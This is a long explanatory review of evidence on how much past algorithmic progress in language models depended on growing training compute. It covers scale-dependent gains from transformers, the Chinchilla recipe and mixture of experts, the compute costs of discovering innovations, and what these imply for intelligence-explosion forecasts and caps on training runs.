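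Davidson's probabilities are closer to Ho's than you would expect from their arguments. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that software alone will deliver at least five orders of magnitude of progress in under a year, and Ho gives about 15% for roughly the same outcome. Davidson calls his article a rough research note and says he isn't sure he disagrees with Epoch AI about the conclusion. He expects compute to matter little early in an explosion, and perhaps a great deal after a few orders of magnitude of progress. That expectation depends on how well research labour can replace compute, which is a separate dispute.

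### New pools of ideas

Forethought's 2026 notes on scale-dependent algorithms take a third position, in which past rates of progress may be a poor guide in either direction.

On one view of research, the same improvements are available to find however much compute researchers have. Extra compute lets them run more experiments, but making each experiment larger doesn't make a good idea easier to recognise. An idea that gives a 3x improvement today would give the same improvement if somebody found it two years from now. If this view is right, the historical rate of progress reflects how quickly people find ideas, and it should be a fair guide to what they could do with a fixed stock of chips.

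In the other picture, each level of compute opens a new pool of ideas that bring little or no benefit below that level. Researchers gradually explore a pool as more of them get access to enough compute. An idea worth 3x today might be worth 100x when somebody finds it later and uses it in a much larger run. If this picture is right, past progress depended on a steady supply of new pools, which would also explain how discovery kept pace while the older pools ran down.

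This suggests that an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware is less likely, because no new pools of algorithmic improvements would open up. Forethought illustrates this with Gundlach and colleagues' results. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months while companies were scaling up, but only about every 13 months if training compute is held at 10^18 FLOP. Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the one-time switch to the transformer.

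But if each pool of improvements is different, the sizes of the old ones are little guide to the size of the next. Suppose companies scale training runs from about 10^27 to 10^32 FLOP before AI takes over the research. The AI might then find a great many improvements that effectively didn't exist at the lower level. Forethought therefore thinks that accepting the scale-dependent picture could raise or lower someone's estimate of the chance of an explosion. It leans towards larger pools at higher compute, but argues for this mostly by analogy. A human brain is roughly a scaled-up primate brain, yet people can do many things that other primates can't, and there is probably more to gain from organising 10,000 people well than from organising ten.

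The case for raising the estimate requires companies to expand their compute before the explosion begins. It is much weaker for automated researchers confined to the chips of 2026, who would have only the pools that are already open. The newest pool might still be rich, since few people have had the compute to explore it, and only for a short time, but nobody has measured how much is left.

### Limits on training runs and on research

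One of Forethought's two policy conclusions is that a cap on the size of training runs would work better than its supporters have assumed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a treaty proposal, would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP. It assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, so after five years a run at the limit would match a run of about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP with today's methods. The proposal therefore also restricts algorithmic research, a measure it calls controversial and normally a bad idea.

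If much of the threefold decline came from growing training runs, a cap would stop that part. With a halving time of 13 months, five years of progress would make 10^24 FLOP equivalent to about 2.5 × 10^25, a tenth of the other figure, so there would be less need to restrict research. The 13-month figure is only an illustration because it applies to runs of 10^18 FLOP, and the rate at 10^24 could be different.

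Cunningham and colleagues' suggestion supports the opposite view. A lasting cap on compute would give researchers a strong reason to look for methods that work well under it. Past progress took place while compute was growing, so we can't tell from it how many such methods they would find. The conclusion that progress depends on scale also rests mainly on pretraining loss. Forethought thinks it likely that reinforcement learning and other later stages of training depend on scale too, but acknowledges that there is no conclusive evidence.

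The other conclusion is that governments would struggle to hold back algorithmic progress while allowing compute to grow. A plan called *AI 2040* would do roughly this, with training runs increasing from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035 while algorithmic progress slows. Growth in compute would keep opening new pools, and it would make undiscovered methods more valuable and easier to notice. If a method's gain grows as compute to the power of 0.2, as in the earlier hypothetical, a millionfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 16. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had invented the transformer by 2026. Even a badly built transformer might then beat an LSTM by 100x, compared with 1,000x for a well-built one, and any team that tried it would see the difference.

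If a method shows its advantage only in very large runs, only the few organisations that can do such runs can discover it by testing it, and a government could supervise them more easily than thousands of small groups. This protection would fail if Greenblatt is right about prediction, because a small group could then recognise the method from small experiments and publish it for the large companies to use.

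## How much past progress came from changes whose benefit grows with scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to reconstruct the measured progress of 2012 to 2023 from individual innovations to find out how much of it depended on growing compute. They trained small models with and without well-known innovations, fitted scaling laws to the results and extended those laws to larger compute budgets. The team has revised many of its numbers since the study first appeared in November 2025, and the figures below come from the revised version unless noted otherwise.

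### What the innovations add to a small model

The team first ran ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. For each innovation, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3 without it. That loss corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about 200 equally likely tokens. A modern transformer reaches it with roughly 10^15 FLOP, which takes one H100 less than three seconds.

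Most of the gains were below 2x:

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising the numbers before each main operation instead of after it | 1.87x |
| AdamW, the usual optimisation procedure, instead of the older and simpler SGD | 1.67x |
| Rotary embeddings instead of the original way of encoding word order | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU, a newer form of the nonlinear function inside the network | 1.17x |
| Newer schedules for how fast the parameters change during training | under 1.05x |

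The complete modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separately measured gains. Gundlach and colleagues compare the separate measurements to testing a Model T engine in a modern car. The car would run worse than the original Model T because its other parts do not suit the engine, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

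They also undid four changes at once to get an old-style transformer close to the 2017 design. The modern version was 1.33x as efficient as the old one, compared with a predicted 3.55x. The size of this shortfall is uncertain, because the 1.33x comes from curves fitted across many model sizes, while individual training runs give 2.7x.

For innovations they did not test, the team took rough values from other papers: 2x for mixture of experts, 3x for better datasets and 1.6x for better tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens). Multiplied by the 7.9x, these give about 76x. Ho and colleagues extrapolated 22,000x, which leaves a factor of about 290 unaccounted for.

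### The transformer's growing advantage

To look for the missing factor, the team trained LSTMs, old-style transformers and modern transformers at a range of sizes. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to about 20 million, and all of them learned from the same collection of web text. After subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9, the team found that each family followed a power law:

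| Design | Reducible loss falls as |
|---|---|
| LSTM | C^(−0.067) |
| Old-style transformer | C^(−0.089) |
| Modern transformer | C^(−0.093) |

The two transformer lines are almost parallel, so the changes between them bring nearly the same gain at every scale. The LSTM's line is clearly shallower, so the transformer's advantage over it grows with scale. That advantage was 7.9x at a loss of 5.3 and 29x at a lower loss, and extending the lines to the training budgets of 2017 gives about 77x. With these exponents, the modern transformer's gain over the LSTM grows as the LSTM's compute to the power of 0.28 (1 − 0.067/0.093), so the gain almost doubles each time the LSTM's compute rises tenfold.

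The advantage was already 7.9x in some of the smallest language models anyone would train, so these results don't suggest that finding the transformer took a lot of compute. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, chips Nvidia introduced in 2017.

### From the Kaplan recipe to the Chinchilla recipe

The other scale-dependent change corrected a mistaken recipe for dividing a training budget between model size and data. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published that recipe in 2020, and it put most of any increase in the budget into model size. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. Developers call the newer recipe Chinchilla, after the model that DeepMind trained with it.

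If N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens and C the training compute, the recipes are:

Kaplan: N = 3.6 × 10^(−6) · C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10^4 · C^0.27

Chinchilla: N grows as C^0.45 and D as C^0.55

With ten times the compute, a developer following Kaplan makes the model 5.4 times as large and uses 1.9 times as much data, while one following Chinchilla makes it 2.8 times as large and uses 3.5 times as much data.

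Gundlach and colleagues did not test the recipes in training runs. They put both into Hoffmann's formula for the loss, with its published constants, and calculated how much compute the Chinchilla recipe would need to match the loss of the Kaplan recipe. Their equations give these values:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Kaplan: parameters and tokens | Chinchilla: parameters and tokens | Gain from switching |
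|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.4 billion, 12 billion | 0.6 billion, 26 billion | 1.2x |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 50 billion, 43 billion | 5.8 billion, 370 billion | 3.7x |
| 10^24 | 1.2 trillion, 140 billion | 41 billion, 4 trillion | 18x |

The gap widens because the Kaplan recipe trains large models on too little data. In Hoffmann's formula, limited data adds B/D^0.28 to the loss. Under the Kaplan recipe, D grows only as C^0.27, so this term falls as C^(−0.076), and in large models it dominates the reducible loss. Under the Chinchilla recipe, the whole reducible loss falls as C^(−0.154), about twice as steeply. The gain from switching therefore eventually grows roughly as the square root of compute.

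At around 10^19 FLOP the two recipes give almost the same loss, so in this case the benefit could not be seen in small models. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that the correction took until 2022 because it made little difference until training runs became very large, and because finding the mistake required an expensive set of large runs. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, says he is no expert on training language models. Smaller runs could in principle have exposed the error, because the recipes differ on how fast the best model size grows even where their losses match, but the loss changes so little near the best size that small runs locate it poorly.

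### Rebuilding the total

For 2023, Gundlach and colleagues assume a training budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Replacing the LSTM with a transformer trained by the Kaplan recipe then brings 352x, switching to Chinchilla brings 3.7x, and the scale-independent innovations bring 2.6x:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360

The factors are rounded. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of the total and the Chinchilla recipe for 16%, so these two scale-dependent changes make up 88%.

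The combined gain from the two changes matters more than how it is split between them. In this calculation, the "Kaplan transformer" is the old-style transformer with a penalty for dividing compute poorly, and switching to Chinchilla removes the penalty. A different estimate of the penalty would shift credit between the two changes but leave their combined gain at about 1,300x. That gain depends on extending the lines for the LSTM and the old-style transformer far beyond the models the team trained.

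The paper's first version gave higher totals, which still appear in the abstract on the website of ICML, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper in 2026.

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer over LSTM at a loss of 5.3 | 6.28x | 7.9x |
| Prediction from multiplying separate gains | 16.7x | 21.7x |
| Transformer over LSTM at 2017 compute | 91x | 77x |
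| Total gain by 2023 | 6,930x | 3,360x |
| Scale-dependent share of the 2023 total (logarithmic) | close to 90% | 88% |

The first version also extended the calculation to a 2025 budget of 2 × 10^23 FLOP, where the total was 21,400x and the scale-dependent share was 91%.

Byrnes found it odd that the first version explained nearly all of the progress Ho and colleagues had estimated, even though it left out known improvements such as methods for handling long texts. The revision eases this problem because it leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues attribute that factor to data, tokenizers, errors in the slopes or many small innovations. Their rough values for datasets and tokenizers would account for most of it (3 × 1.6 = 4.8).

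The match with 22,000x is weak support in any case, because that figure is itself a naive extrapolation and the reconstruction depends on which training budget represents 2023. Meta's Llama 2 70B, released that year, took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, about 60 times the budget in the calculation. With that larger budget, the same lines would give a total four or five times larger.

### Progress with compute held fixed

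In their reconstruction, Gundlach and colleagues also estimate that better algorithms would have produced a total gain of only about 20x if training runs had been limited to 10^16 FLOP. They credit Moore's law, the steady improvement of chips, with 32x over ten years. Developers who could afford only small models therefore gained less from better algorithms than from better hardware.

The 13-month halving time that Forethought uses comes from a similar comparison, based on the first version's figures. Efficiency rose 21,400x by 2025 with the actual growth in training budgets, but only 155x with compute held at 10^18 FLOP. Forethought counts both gains from 2017, which gives doubling times of about 7 and 13 months. Counting from 2012, when the generic LSTM design used in the experiments was already available, lengthens them to about 11 and 21 months.

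Nearly all of the slower rate comes from the move to the transformer, because the Chinchilla recipe brings almost no gain at 10^18 FLOP. The 2.6x from scale-independent innovations, spread over the six years from 2017 to 2023, is about 17% a year. Byrnes guesses that core improvements other than the transformer and its scaling recipe have brought less than 10x since 2018, or about 30% a year. Neither figure includes better data or reinforcement learning.

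A forecaster can therefore get almost any rate of algorithmic progress with fixed compute, depending on whether they expect another innovation like the transformer. Two large innovations in a decade are too few to estimate how often they occur.

Gundlach and colleagues also calculate how an old invention can look like continuing progress. They imagine a series of modern transformers with mixture of experts, each trained with more compute than the last but otherwise identical. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but stays at 2x when compared with ordinary transformers.

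The 63% measures how fast a developer who had stayed with LSTMs would be falling behind. A company that wants to know how much its software will improve without new chips should compare new methods with its current model, not with an LSTM.

### How firm the extrapolation is

The largest transformers in the experiments took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP to train, by the 6ND rule. The 2023 budget is about 65,000 times larger, so small errors in the slopes can change the total a lot. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by changing the difference between the LSTM's exponent and the transformer's by 25% in each direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed. The total ranged from 485x to 35,860x.

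When the team changed the slope but kept the formula's other constant fixed, the range was 17x to 2.16 million x. That test overstates the uncertainty, since it also changes the predicted losses for models they had trained and measured.

The share of progress that comes from scale-dependent changes varies much less than the total gain. If the scale-independent gain stays at 2.6x, the two scale-dependent changes account for about 85% of the total on a logarithmic scale when the total is 485x, and 91% when it is 35,860x. They would therefore still dominate if the slope were off by a fairly large amount, but not if the LSTM and transformer lines were parallel.

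The most likely source of such an error is the LSTM. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers but very little time on LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings might narrow the gap. They did test a range of settings, including eight learning rates at each of 11 model sizes for every design. A two-layer LSTM did worse than a one-layer one. They also tried dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and which older LSTM recipes recommended, but left it out because it raised the loss from 5.9 to 6.5.

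Two other choices could bias the comparison in opposite directions. The LSTM's training traced errors back through only 32 tokens at a time, which may have favored the transformer by stopping the LSTM from learning longer patterns. But the models read only 128 tokens at a time, which may have favored the LSTM, because a transformer's ability to look back at earlier words should matter more in longer texts.

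A plain LSTM is also a poor proxy for the models the transformer replaced, which already used attention. Some of the 77x gain therefore probably came from advances made before 2017. The single translation models that the transformer beat that year took only about 3 to 7 times as much compute as it did, although those ratios understate the gain and come from a different task.

Earlier research on slopes is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study of speech models in which transformers improved more steeply than LSTMs, and a 2022 study of translation models that found little difference in how several designs, including a transformer-LSTM hybrid, improved with more data. Nobody has published a comparison of well-tuned LSTMs and transformers anywhere near 10^22 FLOP, and few people have a reason to pay for one.

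### The dispute over mixture of experts

Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture of experts as a 2x gain at every scale, based on several papers that compare such models with ordinary ("dense") ones. They call the value uncertain and leave a proper study to others. Forethought argues that this understates the role of scale, because two papers devoted to the question found larger gains that grow with compute.

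In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, to measure how much compute a dense model needs to match a mixture of experts. The mixture of experts' advantage grew with training compute, and also as the model used a smaller fraction of its experts for each token. From runs of up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP, they predicted a gain of more than 7x at 10^22 FLOP for a model that uses about 3% of its experts at a time.

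They then tested the prediction. A model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which it used 0.85 billion for each token, slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion. Both trained on the same trillion tokens, so the dense model took about seven times as much compute. The formula's prediction therefore held outside the range of the original runs. But this is only one comparison, and training both models on the same amount of data does not give each design its best split of compute between model size and data.

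*Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski et al., 2024) estimated a much larger gain of 20x at 10^20 FLOP, rising above 40x beyond 10^25. It drew on more than 100 experiments that varied the size of the experts, using models of up to 3.7 billion parameters. Earlier studies had found that the advantage over dense models shrinks as models grow, and one concluded that dense models would eventually perform better. The paper attributes the conflict to those studies keeping the amount of training data or the size of the experts fixed. In its fits, a mixture of experts needs longer training to be competitive but benefits more from additional data.

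Their figures at very large scale may be unreliable. The fitted irreducible loss is 0.47, compared with about 1.7 to 2.0 in the language-model studies that Gundlach and colleagues survey. Irreducible loss depends on the text, but a difference this large suggests that the curve may bend in the wrong place when extended by several orders of magnitude.

Other work gives reasons to expect limits. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) reviews earlier findings that the benefit falls sharply beyond 256 experts. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) examines theoretically when adding experts mainly changes the constants in a scaling law rather than its exponents, in which case the gain would be the same at every scale.

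Some of the disagreement arises because the flat 2x is based on a constant number of experts. Gundlach and colleagues consider better ways of scaling that number too recent for a study that ends in 2023. Timing can't be the whole explanation, though, because the Switch Transformer experiments had already shown a 7.5-fold saving in training steps in 2021.

If compute stops growing, how fast a gain grows with compute matters more than how large the gain is. Tian and colleagues' formula implies that the advantage of their 3% design rises by about a quarter for each tenfold increase in compute, and Krajewski and colleagues' figures imply a rise of about 15%. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM more than doubles for the same increase. The benefit of mixture of experts therefore probably depends on scale, but only mildly, and a company whose compute stopped growing would keep nearly all of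 it.

### Evidence from released models

Studies of released models avoid extrapolating from tiny ones, but Whitfill explains that companies' own choices could bias the estimates in either direction. If companies with better unpublished algorithms also use more data, a statistical fit attributes the algorithms' effect to the data, and algorithmic progress looks too slow. If better algorithms let companies use less data, progress looks too fast. In simulations with a true rate of 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% when hidden algorithm quality and data had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5.

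Gundlach and colleagues cite Whitfill's note as a sign that progress may be an order of magnitude smaller than Ho and colleagues estimated. But Whitfill's ninefold correction applies to the growth rate, so it shrinks a cumulative total by far more than ninefold. Dividing the whole rate by nine would turn a total of 22,000x into about 3x. The direct comparison of a modern transformer with an LSTM gives 7.9x even in a tiny model, so the full correction can't be right, though a smaller one might be. Whitfill recommends controlled experiments as a solution. The scaling runs are such experiments, but they rely on a long extrapolation.

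*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) relates the scores of 809 language models on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, to their training compute, release period and developer. The models were released between October 2022 and March 2025. Between the first and last periods, progress shared across the industry raised efficiency 7.5x. The training compute of the best-scoring model rose nearly 5,000x, from Llama 2 70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The paper attributes 80–90% of frontier performance to compute.

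The 5,000x figure is doubtful. Companies rarely disclose the compute behind their largest models, so Mertens and colleagues used outside estimates, which put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. That is about 40 times the 10^26 FLOP that other participants in this debate take as the 2025 frontier. GPT-4.5 also scored well below what the statistical model predicts for that much compute. The model-specific factor fell between the two models by the equivalent of a roughly 44-fold loss of compute, which is what an overestimate of this size would produce. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models that relied on those outside estimates, they still found that compute was the main driver of frontier progress.

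Mertens and colleagues' finding that compute plays a large role differs from Gundlach and colleagues' finding that algorithmic gains depend on scale, because extra compute improves a model even if the algorithms never change. Mertens and colleagues' statistical model assumes that shared progress multiplies compute by the same factor at every scale, so it can't measure scale dependence directly. If an innovation's benefit grew with scale, scores should rise more steeply with compute in later periods. They checked for such a change and found none that was statistically significant, but the models varied so much that the check could easily have missed a modest one.

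The 7.5x is harder to reconcile with the idea that progress nearly stops when compute stops growing. Almost all of these models are transformers, so the switch from LSTMs contributes nothing, and the gain came over about a year and a half, which is far faster than 17% a year. Benchmark scores also reflect better data and further training after pretraining, which the scaling experiments leave out. The entire gain had appeared by the middle period, from late 2023 to mid-2024, and the estimate for the last period is slightly lower.

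Below the frontier, the compute needed for a given score fell much further. Among major developers, the smallest model to reach 15% on MMLU-Pro, after a correction for guessing, took 50 times less compute by the end of the period than the first one had. This drop may still have depended on scale, because the later model, Nvidia's Minitron 4B, is a cut-down version of a much larger one, and the estimate leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

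## How much compute it takes to find and confirm an improvement

An innovation that helps only large models may still have taken little compute to find, so the compute used for discovery has to be measured separately. The most systematic attempt is *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Barnett estimated the compute used to develop 36 pretraining innovations found in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3. He chose methods that developers had built into these models or their direct predecessors, regardless of how often other researchers cited them.

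### The cost of 36 innovations

For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total number of operations needed to train every model in the original paper, including the ablations. He also recorded the combined peak speed of the hardware. Training the models in the transformer paper took an estimated 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight chips that together were less than a tenth as fast as a single H100.

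Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no training compute. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same calculation or of spreading it over many chips. Because the result is mathematically identical, researchers don't have to train a whole model to check these methods, but a realistic test can still take a lot of hardware for a short time. PTD-P, a method of splitting a model across chips, needed hardware with the combined speed of about 480 H100s.

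The other 27 range from 2 × 10^18 FLOP, for a memory-saving form of attention, to 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, for training models to predict several tokens at once, a 200,000-fold spread. The median is 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP, or about 20 hours on a hundred H100s running at 40% of their peak speed.

Barnett describes the compute requirements of these 27 improvements as doubling each year. His fitted growth rates are 2.5x a year for total operations (95% confidence interval 1.9x to 3.4x) and 2.1x a year for hardware speed. Cheaper chips explain only part of this growth, since computing performance per dollar improved by about 1.3x a year.

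Between 2017 and 2024, the compute used to develop a typical published innovation grew 2.5x a year, while the compute used in the largest training runs grew roughly 4x a year. Over the whole period, the first grew about 660-fold and the second about 16,000-fold, so the compute behind a typical innovation became about 25 times smaller relative to the largest runs. This is evidence against the view that only near-frontier experiments produce useful ideas, at least for innovations that companies or academics publish.

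### What a cap on compute would have ruled out

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a limit on compute. He found that limiting training compute to that of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have excluded only about half of them, as would limiting a research group's hardware to eight H100s. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

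Sorting the entries in his table by date makes the result look less reassuring for anyone who expects cheap discovery to continue:

| Year of publication | Innovations | Within 10^21 FLOP | Within 10^22 FLOP | Within 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2020 | 11 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| 2021–2023 | 17 | 10 | 13 | 15 |
| 2024 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| All | 36 | 18 | 24 | 29 |

A cap of 10^21 FLOP would have allowed half of the innovations on the list but none of the eight from 2024. Either newer ideas need larger tests, or researchers ran larger tests because they had the chips. The catalogue doesn't show which, because it records how much compute researchers used, not the minimum they needed. Barnett expects that under a cap researchers would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and turn to ideas that take less compute to develop.

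The result for hardware is less certain, because Barnett could find the hardware used for only 23 of the innovations. Ten of the other 13 took more than 10^22 FLOP, so they probably used more than eight H100s. A hardware cap might have delayed them rather than prevented them, because eight H100s can perform 10^22 FLOP in about five weeks and 10^23 in about a year.

If the trends continue, the median compute used for the compute-heavy innovations will reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028. A company with 10^27 FLOP a year for experiments could run a thousand projects of that size a year. If the compute per project then kept rising 2.5x a year and the company got no new chips, it could run only about ten a year five years later. The prospects for a software intelligence explosion therefore depend a great deal on whether projects use more compute because they need it or because more is available.

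### What published papers leave out

Published papers describe the ideas that worked. If a laboratory tries 20 ideas for each one it publishes, and each takes about the same compute, an innovation takes 20 times the compute shown in its paper. Barnett calls his figures a lower bound on the compute researchers used, but not on the compute they needed. He suggests interviewing researchers to learn how much compute they use on failed ideas, a figure companies have little reason to disclose.

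The figures can also leave out the compute used for confirmation. For the Chinchilla scaling laws, Barnett counts about 10^23 FLOP. That total must exclude the Chinchilla model itself, whose 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens imply about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. On this accounting, DeepMind used nearly six times as much compute to show that the new recipe worked in a large model as it did to find the recipe. For other innovations, the large-scale confirmation came from other teams in later papers, or from companies that published nothing.

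Barnett's catalogue also gives every innovation the same weight. The transformer and the Chinchilla recipe, which account for most of the gain in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, differ about 2,600-fold in the compute used to develop them, so it is hard to say how much compute it would take to find the next large gain. The catalogue also excludes reinforcement learning and other later stages of training, as well as the unpublished methods of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

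### From small runs to large ones

Laboratories try to avoid testing every idea at large scale. They train a series of small models of increasing size, often called a ladder, with and without each proposed change. They fit a scaling law to each version and extend both curves to predict which would perform better at the scale they care about. They then test the most promising changes in a few larger runs and check whether the results match the predictions.

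OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes the best-known forecast of this kind. OpenAI fitted a power law with an irreducible loss to models trained in the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the training run started, without using any of its partial results. Using models with up to a thousandth of the compute, it also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems. Other abilities were harder to predict. For example, GPT-4 reversed the trend on one test where earlier models had got worse as they grew.

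These forecasts can take relatively little compute. Barnett estimates that the experiments behind Llama 3's scaling laws used 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 0.2% of what Meta used to train the largest Llama 3 model.

Preparation for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in 2025, seems to have taken much more compute. OpenAI staff discussed it in a video that year. According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, machine-written notes on the video, they started work about a year before the training run and used scaling studies to check that the benefit of each new feature persisted. *GPT 4.5*, a page of quotations from the video, includes the remark that OpenAI had "a number of very large de-risking runs". If each used a tenth of the final run's compute, ten would have used as much as the final run.

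In an academic study, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared eleven optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. They first used models of 130 to 520 million parameters to tune the hyperparameters, the settings that a developer chooses before training, such as how fast the parameters change. They then identified the settings whose best values shifted with scale, tuned those in six more combinations of model size and data, and fitted a formula to predict the best values for a larger model. In a check at 1.2 billion parameters, the predicted settings for the usual optimizer, AdamW, gave a loss within 0.003 of the best found by a full search. After this check, the team used the formula to choose settings for training models of that size with several optimizers. By the 6ND rule, individual training runs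 ranged from about 2 × 10^18 to 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP.

### How errors grow with distance

A forecast becomes less reliable the further it reaches beyond the runs behind it. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that uncertainty about the exponent has a larger effect as that distance grows. Suppose the reducible loss really falls as C^(−0.100), but a team's fit gives C^(−0.105). If the curves agree at the largest test run, then forecasting a run r times larger gives an error equivalent to a factor of r^0.05 in compute:

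| Distance beyond the largest test run | Error in equivalent compute |
|---|---|
| 10x | 1.12x |
| 1,000x | 1.41x |
| 10,000x | 1.58x |

Even small errors like these matter when a team has to choose between two methods that differ by about as much. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, note that a language model's loss can fall so slowly with compute that a 2% change in loss corresponds to a 40% change in compute.

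A forecast can look good and still be useless for ranking ideas, because a small error in loss can correspond to a large error in compute. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a scaling law to models of 14 and 30 million parameters and predicted the losses of models up to 20 times larger, with a typical error of about 8%. The paper describes this as a clean transfer, and it may be accurate enough for deciding how much data to buy, but an 8% error in loss corresponds to almost a fivefold error in compute. Part of the error comes from the formula, which was off by about 5% even on the small models. The experiments also included models that saw the same data up to 64 times, which makes prediction harder. When a team compares two recipes, some errors may affect both equally and cancel out.

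Lourie and colleagues attribute much of the unreliability of small experiments to poor tuning. In their tests, trying 4 or 16 combinations of hyperparameters at each model size was too few to estimate a scaling law. Trying 64 gave a rough estimate, and only 256 gave an accurate one. Small models need this much tuning because good settings are rare. Only 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

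They then studied whether a transformer should normalise its numbers before or after each main operation, a question researchers had worked on for nearly three years. They trained about 1,500 models of 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. By their compute ratios, the whole study took less than five times the compute needed to train a one-billion-parameter model, probably around 6 × 10^20 FLOP in total. The results from these small models favoured normalising before each operation, which is now standard practice.

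That is a good example of replacing large tests with many careful small ones, but Lourie and colleagues knew the accepted answer when they started, and the extended curves eventually favored the other design when each design was allowed its own irreducible loss. They chose between the designs by also considering how hard each was to tune and which scaled better within the tested range, so their method still relies on judgement. They also limit it to changes in the model, because changing the data breaks the link between loss and ability that the method depends on.

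### Gains that shrink in larger models

Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, warned that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Ho quotes the remark in his essay for Epoch AI as a reason to think experiments need a lot of compute. The remark is valuable because Paino has seen the tests, but it doesn't include a failure rate.

Developers have used the optimizer AdamW for years, and inventors of alternatives often claim that theirs reach the same loss with half the compute. Wen and colleagues found that many of these claims rested on comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast at training a model with 100 million parameters.

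No alternative optimizer trained models more than 1.4x as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. The best ones, including Muon and Soap, adjust whole matrices of parameters together instead of treating each parameter separately. Their speedup fell from up to 1.4x at 130 million parameters to about 1.1x at 1.2 billion, where they no longer improved scores on standard tests. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion. On this evidence, a small gain would disappear with scale, whereas the transformer's gain grew.

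Qiu and colleagues reached a different result a few months later. They derived rules for changing two training settings, the learning rate and weight decay, as models grow. With those rules, Muon, Soap and a third optimizer called Shampoo stayed about 1.4x as efficient as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When the team kept the settings constant, the advantage disappeared quickly. Even with a plausible rule that works for AdamW, Muon's advantage was less than 1.1x at the largest size.

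The settings may not explain the whole disagreement, because Wen and colleagues had also tuned carefully and the two studies differ in other ways, such as how much data each training step uses. But later results cast doubt on the pessimistic forecast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) tested a version of Muon that holds the overall size of the parameters fixed. This version kept a 20–30% speed-up at 1.2 billion parameters, where ordinary Muon had about 10%, and it beat AdamW in a model with 8 billion. However, the settings in the 8-billion comparison were chosen by hand, and the forecast was not about this version of Muon.

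Companies have also used Muon to train much larger models. Moonshot AI used a variant of it to train Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4 as another model trained with Muon. We can't infer the size of the gain from adoption, but these developers evidently did not expect Muon to make training worse.

### False alarms and missed ideas

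Teams often test an idea in small models first and try it in larger ones only if it looks promising. The larger tests rule out ideas that help only in small models. But the team will miss any idea that looks useless in small models and would have helped in larger ones, because it drops the idea before the larger tests. Josephson's claim that the best innovations take large amounts of compute to discover depends mainly on such missed ideas being common.

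Ideas that work in small models but fail in larger ones (false alarms) are much better documented than ideas that fail in small models but would work in larger ones (misses). This is partly because laboratories retest promising ideas in larger models, but rarely use large amounts of compute on ideas that have already failed. The shortage of known misses is therefore weak evidence that misses are rare.

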